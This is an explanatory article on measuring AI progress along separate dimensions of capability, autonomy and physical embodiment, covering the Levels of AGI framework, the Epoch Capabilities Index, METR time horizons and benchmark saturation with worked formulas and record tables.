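# Measuring AI capability, autonomy and physical embodiment as separate dimensions of progress

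## Why AI progress is measured along more than one dimension

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in capability (what they can do), autonomy (how much they do without people) and embodiment (whether they act on the physical world through a body). Success in one of these dimensions is weak evidence of success in another. Public discussion often treats them as one quantity, so a record score on a mathematics test and a video of a humanoid robot folding laundry can seem to show the same kind of progress.

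### Five systems

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any human. Capability means what a system can do when given a task, regardless of who starts or supervises it, and Stockfish is extraordinarily capable, but only at chess. It has no body. It takes in a position and returns a move, and people decide when it runs and how its moves are used.

A chatbot in its simplest form also waits for a person's input, but it can translate, give advice, draft an essay or write a short program. Its capability in any one of these may be modest. It differs from the chess engine in its generality, the range of tasks over which a level of capability holds.

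A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can work for long stretches without anyone typing. When asked to fix a fault, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests, and tries something else if the tests fail. People easily confuse two properties of such systems, agency and autonomy. Agency is planning and acting over many steps towards a goal. Autonomy is how far a system operates without human involvement, whether because of its design, the permissions its owners grant, or what users do in practice. A programmer who makes the agent ask for approval before every edit reduces its autonomy without changing its agency.

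A scripted factory arm welds the same seam along a recorded path all day. It has embodiment, meaning sensors and moving parts through which it acts directly on the world, and it works without help from one weld to the next. But it does no planning, and if a car door arrives out of position, it may weld in the wrong place. High autonomy of this sort is easy to achieve. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems, makes the same point about scripted office software. This software must score at least 0.95 out of 1 on autonomy within its script, but it is still placed at the lowest of five levels because it fails when conditions change slightly. Language-model agents are one level higher, though they need to score only 0.5 on autonomy.

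A teleoperated humanoid robot, steered by a remote operator, is the opposite case from the factory arm. It may pour coffee or fold a shirt in a room it has never entered, while a person elsewhere, wearing a headset, does the seeing and planning. The robot has a physical body and may perform impressively, but the skill belongs largely to the operator, and a viewer cannot tell this from a video of the robot alone.

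### Models, harnesses, agents and policies

The model is the trained program at the core of a modern AI system. In a chatbot, it is a very large set of learned numbers used to continue a given text. A model alone cannot open a file or run a test. Engineers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act. Most people now call the combination an agent.

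*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed how researchers define and test agents and found no standard definition. The two companies it quotes emphasize different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which mainly describes autonomy. Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use, which is closer to agency.

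A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Agents need a harness, so an agent's benchmark score measures the model and its harness together, and a better harness can raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that someone has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. They still recommend testing whole systems, because results for the model alone would not represent what people deploy.

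A robot's counterpart to the model is its policy, the learned program that turns sensor data, such as camera images and joint angles, into movement. If engineers replace the humanoid's remote operator with a policy, the robot gains autonomy but keeps the same body, and it may well become much clumsier.

### "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) popularized measuring capability, autonomy and physical embodiment separately. It proposed a way for researchers to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI) in stages. AGI is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but the nine earlier definitions it reviews have quite different requirements. OpenAI's charter requires both autonomy and capability, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".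 The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, one of which, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, requires a robot body.

Morris and colleagues put performance on one axis. Level 0 is no AI. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

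The other axis is generality, which has two values, narrow and general. Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both classed as superhuman and narrow. A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating is three years old and covers none of today's systems. It did not come from a test, and the paper proposed no benchmark. The paper also left open which tasks a general system must master and what share of them it must pass, though it gave the expected share as very high but probably below 100%.

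They also left physical tasks out of the definition, observing that most earlier definitions had done so and that physical capabilities seemed to lag behind others. They argued that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't a condition of AGI. They allowed that a system may need a body to gain some knowledge of the world, in which case embodiment would matter to some routes towards AGI even though the definition doesn't require it. Readers of forecasts can easily miss that a system could meet this definition without being able to do simple physical tasks such as lifting a cup.

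Autonomy received a table of its own, with six levels that describe how people and a system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability at which it is likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | Typing in a text editor | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
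| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads; people guide it or do sub-tasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
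| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant (not yet available in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The right-hand column shows how capability relates to autonomy. Morris and colleagues argued that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are common, a driving instructor will want a car that the pupil has to drive. The chess program is at the top of the performance scale but only halfway up the autonomy scale, and a player who consulted it about a single move would be using it at Level 2.

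### What later work added and disputed

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy, which is their power to affect their surroundings. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for generality and Claude scores 3. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Ranking the same systems by autonomy and by generality can therefore produce different orders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the scores by judgement rather than from tests, and most of the systems are now old.

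Efficacy is similar to embodiment but not the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's efficacy higher when people carry out its suggestions than when it acts only in a simulation, and higher still when it acts on objects directly. A chatbot that talks a mechanic through a repair therefore has some efficacy, even though it has no body. It also has physical reach, meaning any ability to change the physical world, including through people or existing machines.

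In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) objects that the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues describe how people choose to deploy a system and omit whether it ever starts anything itself. Presgraves proposes removing every prompt, schedule and outside event, then watching whether any activity continues. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Code scored 2.29 while engaged on a task and 0.57 while idle, and all of its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. These scores deserve little weight because Presgraves was the only rater, worked from public documentation for five of the six systems, and had built the sixth, a companion program that scored highest. Even so, running unsupervised is different from starting unprompted. Morris and colleagues would probably accept that their levels describe deployment, since they defined them as styles of interaction between people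 and AI. Other schemes go further and name each level after the user's role, from operator to observer, while Anthony Aguirre's grades autonomy together with generality and intelligence to identify where danger lies.

Researchers differ on whether to count physical abilities, so two people who say "AGI" may disagree about whether it includes robotics. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, excluded motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) likewise holds that physical capabilities need a separate assessment. Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Morris and Shane Legg, both authors of the 2023 levels, include some physical ability. Their list of ten cognitive faculties has an entry for producing outputs, which covers key presses, mouse movements and motor control,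 defined as control of "a body or robotic actuators". *Physical AI* (2026), a work on robotics, makes physical ability the whole aim. Its "Physical AGI" would have to act effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies, and learn what it lacks without being redesigned for each task.

Capability itself may not be a single dimension. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the objection that AI abilities are "jagged", expert in one domain and poor in the next, so there is no single quantity to track. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten abilities equally and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. GPT-5's score combined full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing with zero for storing new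 long-term memories. Results also depend on which people the systems are compared with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues used only people with the relevant skill. Most adults cannot program, so beating half of the broader group at programming is much easier than beating half of all programmers.

### Three tests of separateness

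Anyone can propose a new dimension of AI progress, so a claim that two dimensions are separate should be tested. The three tests are whether people can change one while holding the other fixed, whether measuring each requires different evidence, and whether the two change at different rates.

Capability and autonomy fairly easily meet the requirement that dimensions can change separately. The owner of a coding agent can demand approval for every command or for none while keeping the same model and harness, or can install a better model and leave the permissions alone. Engineers can replace the humanoid's operator with a policy and keep the body. Some combinations will still be missing in practice, because permission alone does not enable a weak system to do a month's work unaided, but one dimension can depend on another and still be separate from it. Changes that shift several dimensions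 at once are a bigger problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and the complexity of the goals a system can handle. If they are right, comparing a system before and after such an upgrade cannot separate the two effects.

Evidence for capability comes from scores on set tasks, evidence for autonomy from permissions, logs and counts of how often people step in, and evidence for embodied skill from trials with real hardware and real objects. Using one number for two of these dimensions causes confusion. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As Presgraves points out, this figure covers what a system accomplishes once somebody has told it to act. Readers may mistake it for a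 measure of autonomy because the model works through the task alone, but it does not measure how much freedom users actually grant.

Rates of change require dated measurements, and they are hard to compare because percentage points on an exam, hours of work and shirts folded have no common unit. Comparing doubling times helps, as does comparing the dates at which systems pass the same human reference point. Two dimensions might advance together for years and still be distinct, like a child's height and vocabulary. But if sound measures show them advancing at clearly different speeds, a forecast of one cannot substitute for a forecast of the other. Morris and colleagues made a claim of this kind in 2023 when they remarked that physical capabilities seemed to be lagging, but they offered no measurement of the gap.

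## Capability: what a system can do when asked

Researchers cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from how a system performs on tasks. They can err in both directions. A system may fail a task that it could do if someone worded the request differently, or it may succeed only because the answer was in its training data. Wording matters more for AI than for people. A pupil who can solve a problem about apples can nearly always solve the same problem about pears. According to *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), modern systems are markedly sensitive even to changes that nobody designed to mislead them, so assumptions that work in human testing may fail for AI.

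A system such as a chess engine can be highly capable without being general. Capability also differs from knowledge, which is the information a system holds. A model may recite tax law but still fill in a tax return wrongly, while a model with a search engine may complete the return correctly without having memorised the rules.

A system's performance in use, meaning what people get from it in ordinary work, is different again because requests are vague and somebody pays for the computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that testers often use prompts, software and amounts of computing that differ from those in real products, and that benchmark scores leave out speed and price. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* adds that a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or how far its abilities extend beyond the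 test.

### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much test conditions matter. Users can set its reasoning effort, which is the amount of computing it uses to work through a problem before answering. The company Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests on many models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two settings and 57 at the maximum. Astra scored 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it, using a different edition of the index. Raising a model's effort setting can therefore increase its score by more than switching to the next model.

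The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, obtained that figure using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. In its September 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says the same model scored 62.7% with its standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies.

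Both figures are correct. Comparisons between models should use the same harness, while estimates of what people could do with Astra should use its best result, because users can choose the better software. Any capability claim should state the harness and the budget.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. No single benchmark can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to solve this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, and says the index now draws on 41.

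The method adapts item response theory, which test designers developed for people. As the Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) explains, the theory describes each test question by its difficulty and by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones. Ho and colleagues treat each AI model as a student and each whole benchmark as a question. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

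Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.6 should score about 86%, and a model with a capability of 2.1 about 57%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they should score about 23% and 6%.

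Only the scores are known, so a program has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the possible pairings missing. They dropped any model with fewer than four scores. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. If those models do well on the old benchmark and badly on the new one, the program gives the new benchmark a higher difficulty, which also puts models tested on only one of the two on the same scale.

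The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all while halving the slopes would also change nothing. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

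Only differences between ECI values are therefore meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points, based on the two anchors, so on a benchmark with a slope of 3, a gain of ten points would raise a model's score from 50% to about 78%. When Epoch AI launched the index, it also observed that a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

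A model's score can change without a retest, because the program fits all the data jointly and each new result may shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. GPT-5 nano, for example, has 139.8 points in one Epoch AI table and 138.8 in another. Changes of method can also change old scores. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch AI switched to using each model's best result across its settings. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a new statistical model to give the uncertainty estimates a sounder basis.

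### The record from GPT-4 to late 2026

The values up to 2025 below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Astra's score is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the latest record is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These values come from different editions of the index, so differences of a point or two between rows may be artefacts.

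| Model | Date | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152–158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |
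| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

Epoch AI finds that the record capability score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. AIgazine's *AI capability scores jump 89% faster since April 2024* gives the rates as 8.1 points a year before the change and 15.3 after. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

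The earlier rate averages two very different years. The best score rose by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, and then by less than 1 point in the eleven months before Claude 3 Opus. Ho and colleagues found the same break in an earlier version of the data, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in their original units. Their detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when they tested it on simulated data with no acceleration. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Growth in the index probably did accelerate in 2024, but this is less certain than a figure of 90% may suggest.

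Growth has not slowed since. The record rose 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, close to the rate after April 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, released two months later, scored 8 points higher than Astra. That is more than Bogaart and colleagues would have expected from the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but one release is not enough to establish a new rate.

### Ten abilities instead of one curve

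The ECI depends on which benchmarks people happen to have built. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) instead starts from a list of abilities a mind should have. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks.

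The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, but speed stayed at 3 and long-term memory storage at 0.

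The ECI would not have shown that last zero, because a benchmark index can only reflect abilities that somebody has turned into a test with enough scores. A fixed list shows a gap where an ability is missing. However, the list's equal weights are arbitrary. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 52%. The score also has a ceiling, so it cannot rank systems that surpass an educated adult in everything.

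Because physical skills are excluded, a system could score 100% without ever having controlled a robot. None of the ten abilities covers completing a long task, either. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% should not be used as an estimate for the models of late 2026.

### Does capability have a unit?

Capability has no unit like the metre, which is the same amount of length wherever one measures it. Most people would agree that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but there is no agreed way to measure how much more, and the shape of any progress curve depends on how that difference is measured.

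Three models from the ECI data show the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared fifteen months after GPT-4, and GPT-5 appeared fourteen months after that. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, they score 1.60, 1.81 and 2.65, so the second step is four times as large as the first. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3 where GPT-4 scores 50%, the formula predicts 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% for GPT-5, so the second step is only twice the first. The odds of a correct answer on that benchmark would go from 1 to about 1.9 to about 23, which makes the second step 24 times the first. On an easier benchmark with twice the slope, the scores could be 80%, 93% and just under 100%, and progress would seem to be slowing.

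All four descriptions follow from the same three numbers and rank the models in the same order, but they differ on how fast progress is and even on whether it is speeding up. The same problem arises with time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

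Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the choice of S-shaped curve and the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted and stretched. A somewhat different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. There is no reference outside the scores, like the freezing and boiling points of water for a thermometer, to decide between the curves.

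The choice of tests also affects the measured trend. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Test designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If they added many reasoning tests just as reasoning models appeared, part of the acceleration in 2024 may come from the change in tests. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the acceleration it could explain.

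Astra's results show how much a model's score and rank can change between editions of an index. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that Astra scored 61.2 on one edition of the Artificial Analysis index and came fourth among five models. On the edition that Artificial Analysis used in September 2026, it scored 53 at maximum effort and tied for first place. Its score of 57 comes from another reading of the index.

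Defenders of a single scale can reply that benchmark scores agree closely. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main sample was 96 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79 out of a possible 1, and one underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, but under the rule Zhu had set in advance, they did not measure a separate ability.

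Models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others, which is good evidence that calling a model "more capable" means something. Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better at almost everything, just as shoe size and reading skill correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. Removing its influence cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was so large that the true fall could be zero.

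A single number also loses some information. Zhu hid each professional benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The three-factor summary also did better with the other statistical methods that predicted best, but worse with two others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a benchmark of image understanding.

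Which current model is best also depends on the task. Lee reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI and has the highest score in mathematics, 170, but that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

The correlations show that capabilities are related, but they don't provide a unit for measuring them. Zhu's average of 0.79 is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and would stay the same if one end of every scale were stretched. The ECI is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which models are more capable, but a weaker guide to whether progress has doubled in speed. Claims about the shape of the progress curve should state which scale they use.

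### What saturation proves

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had previously solved. QbitAI gives these figures in its September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and OpenAI rounds the score to 98%.

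The result sets a lower bound on what AI can do in mathematics. Models can now solve problems that almost no model could solve in mid-2025, so Tier 4 is no longer evidence of a limit. The rise from 5% to 98% is also hard to attribute to the choice of scale, since any sensible scale would show a large improvement.

The score gives a lower bound on Astra's mathematical ability but does not show how far above that bound Astra is. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, moving from 97% to 99% takes as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 75%. With 43 problems, one lucky or unlucky answer changes the score by more than 2 points, so a much stronger model could be indistinguishable from Astra. This test would not detect further progress, so a score that stayed at 100% would not mean that mathematical ability had stopped improving. OpenAI says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing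 open problems. If so, its ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure, and open problems are a better test of it.

Every benchmark has this limitation in some form. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off designers face. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models well within a narrow range and is useless outside it. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

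Saturation is also weak evidence about neighbouring abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer hacking, but according to noze it scored 39.0% on a version that testers had rebuilt from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer problems may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the older vulnerabilities during training. The two scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations. AI systems may also be weak at learning from experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to improve at it through repeated attempts. Those results predate both Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and may not hold for newer models.

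## Agency: carrying a long task through to its goal

A model that answers hard questions well may still fail at a job that takes hundreds of steps. For such a job, the model has to choose the steps, detect when one has gone wrong, and keep to the original aim. Agency means planning and acting over many steps towards a goal. It comes in degrees, and some ordinary machines have part of it.

A thermostat has almost no agency, even though it acts thousands of times in a winter to keep a room at the same temperature. It compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the boiler on or off by a fixed rule, without any planning.

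A chess engine plans by searching through many possible continuations before each move, and in a full game it may make sixty moves towards checkmate. It has agency, but only on a chessboard, where the rules never change and the position holds nearly everything the engine needs to choose its next move. A coding agent has to find out which files matter, decide what to try, keep track of what it has ruled out, and change its plan when a test fails. Its individual decisions may be much worse than the engine's, but it pursues its goal in a setting that nobody has specified for it in advance.

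*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics of agentic systems, which a system can have to different degrees. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means its makers designed or trained it to pursue a particular objective. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

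A system can have one of these marks and lack another. The thermostat has a very direct impact, since nobody approves each firing of the boiler, but it does no long-term planning. A chess engine plans far ahead but has no direct impact if a person moves the pieces. A coding agent's impact is more direct if the programmer doesn't have to approve each command. Required approval is a matter of autonomy, so a score that adds up all four marks would mix autonomy with agency.

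### Goal-directedness as a share of ability

Goal-directedness can also describe a model's behaviour rather than its design. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it is given. They test the component skills of a task separately, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. They then use the results to estimate how well the model should do on the whole task, and compare this with how well it actually does.

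Suppose a model's skills should let it complete 80% of a set of tasks, but it completes only 60% because it stops gathering information too early. In a simplified version of the measure, it is applying three-quarters of its ability to the goal. Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and that prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. They tested models that are now well over a year old, but their distinction between lacking skill and not using it still matters, because a plain success rate does not separate these two causes of failure on long tasks.

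### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best-known figures for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR draws on three collections of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark covered the range from 2019's GPT-2 to the models of 2025. The 66 shortest tasks in the original study were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The longest included research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

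Each task has to be a coherent piece of work, and this requirement connects the time horizon to agency. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

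METR then pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

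To test a model, METR puts it in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. For each model it fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its capability index, to the results. Written out, the curve is:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since a task with t = h has a predicted success rate of one half. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as:

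horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on the slope.

### A worked example

Log-odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and that every doubling of task length lowers its log-odds by 0.6. (In METR's formula this makes β about 0.87.)

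At one hour, the odds of success are 1 and the log-odds are 0. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so its log-odds are −1.2, which gives odds of about 0.30 and a success rate of 23%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, reaching 1.39 requires a task about 2.3 doublings shorter than one hour, or about a fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

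| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

This decline is gentler than it would be if the model had an independent 50% chance of getting through each hour of work. In that case, it would finish a four-hour task only 6% of the time. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how well they suit an AI system. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length.

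Real slopes vary between models. Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is nearly 11 times the second, which implies a slope of about 0.4 per doubling instead of 0.6.

### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

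In January 2026 METR released a second edition of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The values below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

The source for GPT-6 Astra's result is weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information for it. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November.

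| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
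| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (date of METR's result) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

The January values contain a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its program was meant to find the best-fitting curve, but it also applied a penalty known as regularisation. This penalty usually favours flatter curves, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the original tasks, 3 hours 34 minutes on the January set, and about 3 hours in Timothy Lee's list, published after the correction.

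All editions show exponential growth, but they give quite different speeds.

| Period and edition | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
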